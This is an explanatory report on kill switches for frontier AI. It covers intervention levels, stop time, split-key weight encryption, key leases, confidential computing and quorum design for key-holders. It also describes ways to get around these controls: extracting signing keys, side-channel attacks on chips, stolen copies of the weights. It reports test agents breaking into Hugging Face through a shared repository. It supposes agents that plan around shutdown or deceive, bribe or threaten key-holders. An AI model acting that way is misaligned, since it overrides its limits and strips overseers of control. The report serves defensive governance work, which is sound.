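# Kill switches for frontier AI systems: split-key weight encryption, rollback and global pause mechanisms

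## How a deployed AI model runs and what can be switched off

A kill switch for an AI system is the technical means and the authority to stop a deployed model quickly. In 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced bills that would require AI developers to keep one ready. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. How quickly one of these models could be stopped, and by whom, depends on where it runs and who owns the machines.

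An AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers learned in training. The file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of specialised chips and runs the model, which is called inference. Very few users have the file. The rest use a hosted model, whose weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and they send prompts and receive responses over a network.

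### The path of a request

When a person types a question into a chat window, the application sends the text and a key identifying the account to the developer's application programming interface (API), through which outside software reaches the model. The systems behind the API differ in detail from company to company, but their main parts are much the same. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into a router that picks a server, a runtime that schedules the work there, and the chips. In the Chinese company Alibaba's production system, described in *RTP-LLM* (2026), a front end first splits the text into tokens, the word fragments a model reads. A load balancer then chooses a worker, weighing how busy each one is against whether it still holds the results of earlier work on the same text.

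A worker is usually a group of chips. Large models do not fit on a single chip, so operators split each model across a group and run many copies of that group, according to *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026). Each group running Claude has tens of chips or more, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The postmortem also lists three routes by which users reached Claude at the time (Anthropic's own API, Amazon's cloud and Google's) and three families of chip that Claude ran on.

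The number of copies can be very large. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) counted 875,921 serving instances, each a running copy of a model, on a single commercial platform over twelve months. These handled 6.12 billion requests for 9,174 models. The count is a total for the year, not the number running at once, so copies must have started and stopped constantly. A stop order therefore has to cover copies that start later as well as those already running.

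The chosen worker produces its answer one token at a time, running the model once per token and checking after each whether the answer is complete. Generation can be stopped at any of these checks, which happen many times a second. Even without an interruption, a copy that receives no new requests soon stops producing output. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, a request took from less than a second to tens of seconds. Cutting the power erases the copy in chip memory but leaves the file in storage, where anyone with access can load it again. Schemes that encrypt the weights and divide the key among several holders try to prevent this.

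Redundancy makes a deployed model harder to shut down. Routers steer traffic around failed servers, and data centres keep backup systems to save work through an outage. The Indian Express (2026) cited both in explaining why pulling one plug would not be enough. Engineers built these systems to keep the service running, and the systems work the same way whether a server fails by accident or is shut down on purpose.

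### What an agent adds

A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, while an agent also takes actions through software tools. An agent includes both a model and a program called a harness, and Lee and colleagues describe how the two work in a loop. The harness sends the model a request, carries out the action the model returns (such as reading a file, running a test or querying a database), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. One session may involve a few such calls or hundreds, and last from seconds to hours. The harness often runs on a customer's machine, outside the model developer's control.

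*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, separates an agent's model from the program that carries out its requests, the distinction that matters most for switching an agent off. When a model is told to send an email, it produces only a request to send it. The program sends the email because it holds the credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys to the mail account. If the model is stopped, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Stopping only the program leaves the model available to all other programs, including a second copy of the same program that someone starts on another server.

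Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. A harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code, and if it loses its connection to OpenAI, it can switch to Anthropic, Google or a Chinese model. Nguyen is right that cutting off one model company may not be enough, but the conclusion seems too strong. A harness that short is easy to restart, but it can do little without accounts to act through, and whoever runs those accounts can revoke its credentials no matter which model the harness uses. Perez similarly argues that the program is conventional software and that conventional measures will stop it. Stopping an agent is harder if it has picked up credentials nobody knows it has.

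Stopping both halves does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or changing database records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts reversal as part of interruptibility and assigns responsibility for it to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the business deploying it, the platform provider or both. It also recommends that developers build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that it works without the agent's cooperation.

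### Levels of intervention

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort the possible interventions by level, from the chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has what they call an intervention owner, the party with technical control over the switch, who need not be the developer. Each also allows narrow cuts and broad ones. Perez has a similar list of six sites and says who typically controls each. Put together, and with the customer's account as a level of its own, the picture is roughly this:

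| Level | Narrow cut | Broad cut | Usual controller | What can keep going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | One request or session | A company's whole account | Model provider, or the customer's administrator | The same model for every other account |
| Model | One version stops answering | All of a provider's models stop | Model provider | Agent programs with instructions in hand |
| Software | One tool or credential | The server that runs the agent program | Business deploying the agent, or its cloud host | The model, and copies of the program elsewhere |
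| Network | One internet address | Links among many addresses | Network or cloud operator | Work on machines already inside the cut |
| Chip | One chip | Every chip under a common control | Cloud operator; in some proposals the chip maker or a regulator | Copies on other chips |
| Data centre | One server | Power to the whole site | Site operator or electricity utility | Copies at other sites |

Products for narrow shutdowns already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Cutting off a data centre, by contrast, stops everything in it, including the work of customers unrelated to the incident. Perez points out that it may also corrupt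 the logs that investigators need afterwards.

The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking the person's address or API access could be enough. An agent that has left a contained environment without its operator noticing may call for several broad cuts at once, which their owners would have to coordinate. Before ordering a measure, an official would need to know where the incident originates, the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The list of six levels may be incomplete. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face after communicating through a shared repository of software components, and Perez concedes that this channel was another place to interrupt them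 that the list omits.

### Who holds the copy

The level at which a model is switched off matters less than who controls the machine the copy runs on. If the developer controls the servers, stopping the model is close to the popular image of a kill switch. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable.

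Copies of a model held by cloud partners or customers are harder for the developer to switch off, though how much harder varies. Amazon and Google serve Claude to their own cloud customers, and changes from Anthropic reach those services, sometimes later than they reach its own. When a customer runs a model inside a closed network, the developer may have no control over it. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that it has no access to Claude and no kill switch once the Defense Department has deployed it, as Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was contesting the government's description of it as a supply chain risk. But the claim is technically unsurprising, because a remote shutdown command needs a connection to the model and works only if the customer hasn't disabled it. Mondaq's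 *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* raises the second problem for local installations in general. The customer can still switch off such a copy.

Unauthorised copies also exist when a thief has taken the weights or an agent has moved them to a machine its operators do not know about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the simple argument for an off switch assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. With an unauthorised copy, the tracing fails. Vermeer calls a global cutoff almost impossible, though he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. It helps defenders that a model needing tens of advanced chips for each copy cannot run on just any computer. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, present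 much the same difficulty, although copying them is legal. The developer can stop its own service but cannot stop copies running elsewhere.

### Stop time

People tend to ask how fast a kill switch acts. A better measure is stop time, which runs from the first harmful behaviour to a confirmed stop and has four stages:

**stop time = detection + decision + execution + verification**

To stop a deployed model, someone has to notice that something is wrong, someone with authority has to decide what to do, a person or system has to carry out the order, and someone has to check that the copies have stopped. These four stages happen in sequence, so the total time is at least as long as the longest stage and at most four times as long. Suppose, with invented figures, that detection takes three hours, the decision 30 minutes, execution two minutes and verification 20 minutes, for a total of 232 minutes.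 Making execution instant would save two minutes, while halving the detection time would save 90 minutes.

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem dates the stages of a comparable case, though the fault affected quality and was not an emergency. On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests to the wrong servers. For weeks user complaints looked like the usual ones, and the company opened an investigation only in late August. It began deploying a fix on 4 September. The fix had fully reached Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September, 44 days after the fault began. An emergency block should go out much faster than a repair, because nobody has to test whether the answers are still good. But detection took about half of the 44 days, and any change is complete only when it reaches the last platform.

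A company can limit how long responders have to decide whether to pause activity. Axios reported that since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes is too long to stop one of the failures Perez describes, in which an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Preventing harm that fast requires limits, set in advance, on what the agent may do without approval.

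Verifying that a model has stopped gets the least attention, and the method depends on who holds the copy. A developer can check a list of running instances on its own servers. If the copy is on a customer's closed network, the developer has to take the customer's word or send an inspector. If the weights have been stolen, there is no list to check, so nobody can be confident that every copy has stopped.

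### Factory switches and the word "switch"

Industry has long used emergency stops. Under the international standard for machinery, a single human action triggers the stop, which overrides every other function. Chemical plants cannot always stop so abruptly, because cutting the power in the middle of a reaction may release the material the stop was meant to contain. They rely on safety instrumented systems, in which sensors measure a quantity such as pressure and, when it crosses a threshold, automatic valves bring the plant to a safe state in a set order. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a similar arrangement for AI, in which each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working without it.

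An AI shutdown system differs from a boiler's safety valves in two ways. No instrument measures harmful behaviour in a model as a gauge measures pressure, so the threshold for shutting it down is a matter of judgement. A capable agent might also plan around its shutdown controls, which a boiler cannot do. Outsiders can attack a shutdown system too. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers.

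Even a good switch depends on someone deciding to use it. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which would have taken a moment. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

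Several specialists would drop the word "switch". Nitzberg told Hall that one big switch shuts off all the machines in a factory, but that for AI this is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks companies have no hope of using them well without policies settled in advance. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute finds the metaphor reductive because so many interconnected technologies are involved. Perez objects that the word makes stopping sound purely mechanical and suggests that a single act takes a machine from running to not running.

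These objections are sound for agents with live credentials and for copies scattered among several owners. They are weaker for a developer's own servers, where Vermeer's cable describes the mechanism fairly well. The term is also established in bills and product names, and it does little harm as long as it covers the authority to act as well as the device. A legislator who thinks only of the device will ask whether a company has one, and the company can truthfully say yes even if a customer's copy is still running in a building the company cannot enter.

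## Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

A developer that gives a customer a copy of its model can keep some control over it by encrypting the weights and holding back the key. The customer cannot run the model until someone releases the key to an approved server. If several institutions each hold a share of the key, no single institution can start the model, and enough of them can prevent a restart by withholding their shares. Stopping a copy that is already running is much harder, because its server has already received the key.

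### Two keys and a check on the server

Most of the design appears in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and a developer with weights of its own to protect. The paper assumes a single key service. Adding a threshold scheme, which divides a secret among several holders, gives a split-key switch with four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, a random number typically 256 bits long.
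2. The developer encrypts the data key with a second key, the master key, which stays in tamper-resistant hardware. The hardware encrypts and decrypts on request but never outputs the key itself.
3. A threshold scheme divides the master key into n shares, so that any k key-holders can use it and fewer than k cannot.
4. A server that needs to run the model sends proof of what software it is running. If the proof is acceptable, k key-holders unlock the data key for it, and the server decrypts the weights in protected memory.

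Using two keys is mostly a matter of convenience. To change the master key, the developer re-encrypts only the 256-bit data key, which takes up 32 bytes, instead of the weights, which take up terabytes for a frontier model. The encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage because a thief who copies them can't use them without the data key.

The proof in the fourth step is called attestation. When the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, known as a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The signed report also contains a public key that the server has just generated. The key service checks the signature and confirms that the measurement is on an approved list. If both checks pass, it encrypts the data key with the server's public key and sends it, so other machines that intercept the reply cannot read it. A server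 with altered software produces a different measurement and gets no key.

The approved list is itself a switch. Removing an entry stops that version of the serving software from starting anywhere and leaves other versions unaffected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that forgetting to remove entries is dangerous. An attacker can start a retired version with a known flaw, which passes attestation because it is still listed, and then use the flaw to reach the weights.

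The reason to divide the master key is that whoever controls the key service can decrypt the model's weights. If a developer uses its cloud provider's key service, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the master key that protects them, and edit the access policy to permit decryption, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The cloud provider could do the same. Under a 3-of-5 scheme, the intruder would have to compromise three key-holders, which is a real obstacle as long as they don't all rely on the same cloud provider.

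### Shamir's scheme

The standard way to divide a key comes from the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. It relies on some school algebra. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The person dividing the secret, known as the dealer, picks a prime number p larger than the secret s, picks k − 1 random coefficients, and forms

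f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Holder number i receives the share f(i). The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. Any k holders with points (xᵢ, yᵢ) can recover it by Lagrange's formula:

s = Σᵢ yᵢ · Πⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) (mod p)

In words, the holders multiply each share by a number that depends only on who is taking part, and add up the results.

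In a 3-of-5 scheme with p = 17 and a secret of 11, the dealer draws two random coefficients. If they are 3 and 5, the polynomial is f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x².

| Holder | 11 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 15 |

If the first three holders take part, their multipliers are (2/1)(3/2) = 3, then (1/−1)(3/1) = −3, then (1/−2)(2/−1) = 1. The secret is

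3·2 − 3·3 + 1·14 = 11

Holders 3, 4 and 5 have multipliers of 10, −15 and 6, which give 140 − 15 + 90 = 215. Dividing 215 by 17 also leaves a remainder of 11.

Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. Holders 1 and 2 can calculate 3·2 − 3·3 = −3, so they know the secret is holder 3's share minus 3. But that share could be any of the 17 possible values, and so could the secret, and no amount of computing power can narrow it down. A real key needs a prime of more than 256 bits, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

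The basic scheme assumes everyone is honest. If holder 3 hands in 10 instead of 14, the sum comes to 7, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that 7 is wrong or who gave the wrong share. Later versions let holders prove their shares are genuine. The dealer is also a weak point because they have seen the whole key. In some protocols, the holders generate their shares jointly, so nobody ever sees it.

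### Using the key without rebuilding it

Shamir's recovery step puts the whole key on one machine. Suppose three key-holders agree on Monday to start a model and send in their shares. The key service rebuilds the master key, decrypts the data key, and should then erase the master key. If an intruder has altered the service so that it keeps a copy, the intruder can use that copy to start the model on Tuesday even if the key-holders refuse. The key-holders would have permanently lost their veto, possibly without knowing it.

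Threshold decryption avoids this by never rebuilding the key. It works with types of encryption in which unlocking a message means raising some number c, sent along with the message, to the power of the secret key. With the secret above, the server needs c¹¹. Each holder raises c to the power of their own share and sends only the result, so the first three send c², c³ and c¹⁴. The server then applies the same multipliers as before, this time as exponents:

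(c²)³ · (c³)⁻³ · (c¹⁴)¹ = c⁶⁻⁹⁺¹⁴ = c¹¹

(For this to work with every set of three holders, the arithmetic must use a group where exponents wrap round at 17, as the shares do.) The server can now unlock this one message. With numbers of realistic size, it cannot recover the exponent 11 from c¹¹, so it needs the holders again for the next message.

This is the better choice for a kill switch because a holder who agreed to the last start can still refuse the next one. But it protects only the master key, since the whole data key ends up in the memory of the server that requested it.

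### A running model no longer needs the key

Inference multiplies the user's input by the weights, and with ordinary methods a chip can only do this if the weights are decrypted. Once a server has started, it holds the decrypted weights in memory and no longer needs either key. If all five key-holders refuse every request from noon onwards, the copies already running will continue. Some will be lost over time as they crash, but an operator can keep the rest running by not restarting them.

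Some researchers have tried to design models that perform badly without the correct key. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a review of four such schemes, describes an image classifier that got 94% of test images right with the correct key and 20% with a wrong one. Another scheme ruined a model's accuracy by changing fewer than 50 of its parameters, which authorised users could change back. The tests used small image models, and attackers could undo several of the schemes by retraining on a fraction of the original data. A commenter on the review raised the more basic problem that the key and the decrypted weights still have to be in the untrusted machine's memory at some point. It is therefore hard to see what these schemes add to encrypting the weights when they are not in use.

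A key lease limits running copies of a model by making the server's permission to run them expire. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, included leases in the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard it released in September 2026. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the serving software must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the software must stop serving the model and wipe its key.

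A stop takes effect within the length of one lease. With ten-minute leases and evenly spread renewals, refusing to renew stops the average copy after five minutes and the last one after ten. Shorter leases stop copies sooner but make the service more fragile, because a key-service outage longer than the lease stops every copy. Ten thousand copies on ten-minute leases also need about 17 renewals a second, far too many for people to approve. The key-holders would probably authorise a longer period, such as a day, and let software handle the renewals within it. They would then need a way to cancel that authorisation early, or the lease would effectively last a day.

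Wiping the key does little good if the decrypted weights remain in the chips' memory. The software has to erase both, along with any copies in the server's main memory or on disk. Erasure is difficult to confirm from the software alone. Siddique points out that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that a production system has wiped its memory. The program may record that it has deleted the weights while a driver or a cache still holds a copy.

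A forced restart is cruder but more dependable. Cutting the power clears the working memory, although an attacker with physical access can sometimes recover its contents in the first moments afterwards. After restarting, the server has only the encrypted file and must request the data key again. If that request is refused, the copy can't run, even if its software would have ignored an expired lease. However, someone who controls the machine has to restart it, and a customer willing to do that could also switch the model off.

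Attestation is meant to keep a lease from depending on the operator's goodwill. The key service releases the data key only to approved software, which includes the code that obeys the lease. If an operator removes that code, the software's measurement changes and the service withholds the key. This works if the hardware is sound, but the software also needs a clock that the operator cannot hold back, since a lease timed by a frozen clock never expires, and a careful review before anyone approves it. As Siddique notes, attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe, and an approved program with a function for exporting the weights still has that function. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes putting the expiry date into the hardware, with chips that require a current licence before running computations of a certain size.

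OPAQUE's standard is at an early stage. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the public demonstration runs the key service and the server in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests check the protocol's logic but skip cryptographic verification of AI chips. OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on separate AMD and Intel servers.

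### Confidential computing on AI chips

Leases and attestation both depend on confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a program's memory even from the machine's operating system. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Debugging tools do not work inside it, and the hardware signs the attestation report.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on interviews with about thirty experts, sets out five security levels, from SL1, a basic level, to SL5, which could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels include encryption of stored weights from SL1 and confidential computing from SL4. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was important, but RAND judged at the time that it was not ready for production on AI chips and noted that existing versions had no protection against physical attack.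 For SL5, RAND called for a device it did not believe anyone had built, a tamper-proof box that would hold the weights and run and fine-tune the model but have no way to output the weights.

RAND's advice was written to prevent theft and does not entirely suit a kill switch. At SL4, the protected environment generates the encryption key and is the only place that stores it. This is sensible protection against thieves, but it leaves outside key-holders with nothing to withhold. A developer that wanted both theft protection and a kill switch could put each key-holder's share in a separate protected machine, so that no machine has the whole master key and no person can read a share.

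Progress towards the higher levels was slow at first. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, and that perhaps some of the most advanced were starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that aims to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart left open whether a developer could offer inference at all at that level. RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, lists hardware-based encryption among the controls for deployed weights.

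The chips have improved faster. Nvidia's recent models encrypt the weights on their way from the processor to the AI chip, and on the newer B200 the links between chips as well. Two 2026 studies measured what this costs by running the same models with the protection on and off:

| Study | Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, inference, tuned software | Under 1% |
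| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, inference, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, inference, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, inference, software as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% |

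The range is wide largely because most of the slowdown on a single chip depends on how the software is set up. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command the processor sends to the chip. They built a test program that imitates one step of text generation, which sends about 181 commands. With encryption on, the step took 2.4 times as long when the program sent the commands one at a time, but only 4% longer when it recorded the whole sequence and submitted it as a unit. Training is different, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data with each other and no setting removes that overhead. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they report the high ones too.

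In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report speed gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower, protected speed. The table gives the same gaps as a share of the ordinary speed. They tested an older chip and did not trace the source of the slowdown, so it is unclear how much of it better settings would remove. Even if the slowdown is 15–20%, loss of speed is no longer a good reason for a developer to reject confidential inference for a dangerous model.

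Asad and Grunseid reported encrypted transfers of about 10 gigabytes a second to each chip. At that rate, a one-terabyte model spread over eight chips would take at least 12 seconds to load, which sets a lower limit on how long the service would take to recover from a mistaken stop. Recovery time also depends on start-up and attestation, which they did not measure.

Security is a bigger problem than speed. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) lists three ways to extract weights from a chip: observing side effects such as its power use or timing, deliberately causing faults, and planting a backdoor. Someone who owns the machine has unlimited time to try the first two. Attackers can also target attestation by extracting the signing key from a genuine chip and using it to sign false reports that approved software is running. Help Net Security notes that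 a valid signature looks the same whether the key is in the chip or in an attacker's hands. An attacker has to succeed only once to receive the data key and decrypt the weights, and never has to renew anything after that.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make such attacks economically or logically unviable. A determined government may be willing to spend a great deal to obtain weights worth billions of dollars. Leases on protected hardware should therefore hold against a company that has signed a contract and against most criminals, but they are much less reliable against a state that has the machines in its own laboratory.

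### Computing on encrypted weights

A more radical design never decrypts the weights. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key, producing an encrypted result. One proposed kill switch would train and run an advanced AI system entirely under this encryption. At least m of n secret custodians would have to combine their shares of the key to give the system readable input or to read its output. They would monitor the input and output and, if they saw dangerous behaviour, destroy enough shares that fewer than m remained. The system could keep computing, but nobody could understand its output, and it could no longer interpret the world or act on it.

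This solves the problem of a model that is already running, because every exchange needs the key, not just startup. The proposal also uses program obfuscation, a less mature technique that hides a program's workings while it runs, to keep anyone from seeing the key when the shares combine. Threshold decryption could do this more simply.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation that homomorphic encryption requires. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that it is not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI inference requires, and Ganji also describes it as computationally demanding, though scalable. If the encryption made each step 10,000 times slower, an invented figure, a model that normally produces 50 tokens a second would take 200 seconds for each token and more than a day for a 500-token answer. The quorum is another obstacle, because the commercial platform that Nixon and colleagues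 studied averaged about 194 requests a second, and people could not inspect traffic at that rate. The custodians would have to hand their shares to automated systems, and someone would have to secure those systems.

A much cheaper alternative is for a developer to install a physical shutdown switch for the server room and give a key to each of several people. Like the encrypted design, this lets a group stop the system together. Both designs depend on people looking at readable output, recognising the danger and agreeing to act. A system able to deceive, bribe or threaten those people could defeat either design without breaking any encryption.

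A model trained under homomorphic encryption is useless to a thief without the key, whereas a server-room switch cannot affect a stolen copy in another building. But ordinary encryption of the stored weights already gives most of that protection with almost no overhead. Homomorphic encryption also protects against someone who reads the weights out of a running server's memory. Confidential computing offers a weaker form of this protection and reduces throughput by a few per cent. As a kill switch for present systems, the physical switch together with encrypted storage looks like a much better trade-off.

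### Deleting the key

Key-holders who withhold their shares can change their minds later, but if they delete enough of them, nobody can decrypt the data key again. Every encrypted copy of the weights then becomes useless, including backups and stolen copies. In a k-of-n scheme this takes n − k + 1 deletions, since that leaves only k − 1 shares. A 3-of-5 scheme therefore takes three deletions, and a 4-of-5 scheme takes two. Raising the threshold makes a model harder to start, but it also makes it easier to lose the model through malice or accident.

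Deleting the key is final only if no spare exists. RAND included an "irrecoverable key policy" at SL5, under which the organisation keeps no alternative way to retrieve a key, so losing the key means losing the data forever. RAND intended this to prevent theft, but a permanent shutdown needs the same rule. Many organisations instead back up their keys carefully.

Even then, some copies may survive. Running servers carry on until something stops them, and a server that has kept the data key can decrypt the file again. The developer may also have unencrypted weights left over from training, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying once the encrypted version is in place. They also warn that thieves may store encrypted weights for years in the hope that someone will break the encryption. The developer's staff still know how they built the model, and with enough chips and data they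 could train something similar. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation.

Deletion also destroys evidence. After a serious incident, investigators will want to run the same model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour and whether anyone tampered with it. Logs show what the model did, but they can't show what it would have done in a slightly different situation. American companies that expect a lawsuit generally have a duty to preserve relevant material, so a developer that deletes its keys in a panic may also create a legal problem. The case for deletion is that somebody might steal a surviving key, or a future owner or government might decide to use it.

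The key-holders can avoid most of this conflict by deciding on deletion separately from the emergency response. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. After an incident, the key-holders could leave it offline, have the running servers restarted, and decide whether to delete the weights months later, when the investigators have finished. Encrypting the logs with a different key would keep them readable whatever happened to the weights.

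Immediate deletion makes most sense when the key-holders are about to lose control of their shares. Suppose an intruder has stolen two shares in a 3-of-5 scheme and is close to getting a third. The three remaining holders could delete theirs, leaving too few shares to recover the key. But if they have time, they could use their shares to issue a new set for the same key and then erase the old ones. The two stolen shares would be useless, and investigators would still have a model to examine.

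## Who holds the keys and how many must agree

The threshold determines both how many key-holders it takes to run a model and how many it takes to stop it. If k of n key-holders must consent before a model can run, any n − k + 1 of them can stop it by refusing. The same number could destroy the key by deleting their shares. A refusal takes effect when the running copies next need to renew their leases.

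| Scheme | Holders needed to run the model | Holders who can stop it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |

Three refusals stop the model under both 3-of-5 and 5-of-7, but under 5-of-7 those three are a minority overruling four colleagues. Anyone who wants to run the model improperly must also win over five holders instead of three. Under 3-of-5, two holders who are certain the model is dangerous cannot stop it while the other three keep signing. Requiring unanimity gives every holder a veto. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance and treats the technology for it as unfinished research.

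### How often a quorum forms

Suppose that each of five holders answers a request in time with probability 0.9, and that their absences are independent. The chance that at least three answer is

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 ≈ 99.1%

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders answer. The same formula gives the risk of compromise. If an attacker controls each holder with probability 0.05, the chance of controlling three or more is about 0.12%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker who controls three holders could either start the model or stop it.

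With 5-of-7 and the same assumptions, a quorum forms 97.4% of the time. The probability that an attacker controls the five holders needed to run the model is about one in 166,000, while the probability of controlling the three needed to block it is 0.38%. The larger scheme is therefore much safer against misuse but somewhat easier to block, accidentally or deliberately.

A 99.1% success rate is fine for a decision that comes up four times a year. But if the holders must renew the model's lease every hour, one renewal in 117 fails, causing an accidental outage about every five days. The holders would also have to sign day and night. This pushes designers towards automatic renewal with a human veto, in which each holder's software signs every request until the holder tells it to stop.

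When software signs renewals automatically, a holder nobody can reach counts towards keeping the model running, whereas with manual signing the same holder counts towards stopping it. An attacker who wants the model to continue then only has to cut the holders off from their veto. If each holder's software stopped signing after a day without a check-in from its owner, an attacker who could not fake the check-in could delay a stop by a day at most.

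### A separate key for stopping

Key holders can stop a model by refusing to renew, but the key service could also accept a stop order, signed with a different key, that makes it reject all renewals whatever the other holders want. A stop key decrypts nothing, so a thief could use it to interrupt the service but not to read the weights. Having a separate key also lets the designer choose how many people must agree to a stop without changing how many must agree to a start.

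The argument for requiring few signatures is that a missed emergency would cost far more than a needless stop. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless stop and L the loss if the model keeps running during a real emergency. Stopping has the lower expected cost when pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + L). If a needless stop costs $10 million and a missed emergency costs $1 billion (invented figures), the holders should stop the model at any probability above about 1%. Few committees would act on a suspicion that weak, and each additional signature required means one more person must share it before the model can be stopped.

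Key holders who disagree with stopping the system are a bigger problem here than key holders who can't be reached. Suppose that in a real emergency each holder can be reached with probability 0.9 and, once reached, agrees to stop the system with probability 0.7. Each holder then signs with probability 0.63.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Stop succeeds in a real emergency | Attacker controls enough holders to force a stop |
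|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 0.12% |

Requiring three signatures would miss about a quarter of real emergencies. Requiring only one gives any attacker or disgruntled holder a better than one-in-five chance of being able to shut down the service, perhaps to extort money. It also lets any holder who panics stop the model, so if each of five holders panics once every two years, the model goes down two or three times a year. Two signatures may be the better choice for a service that hospitals depend on, because a needless stop could do more harm there, while one is probably right for an internal test of an unreleased model, where a stop would do little harm.

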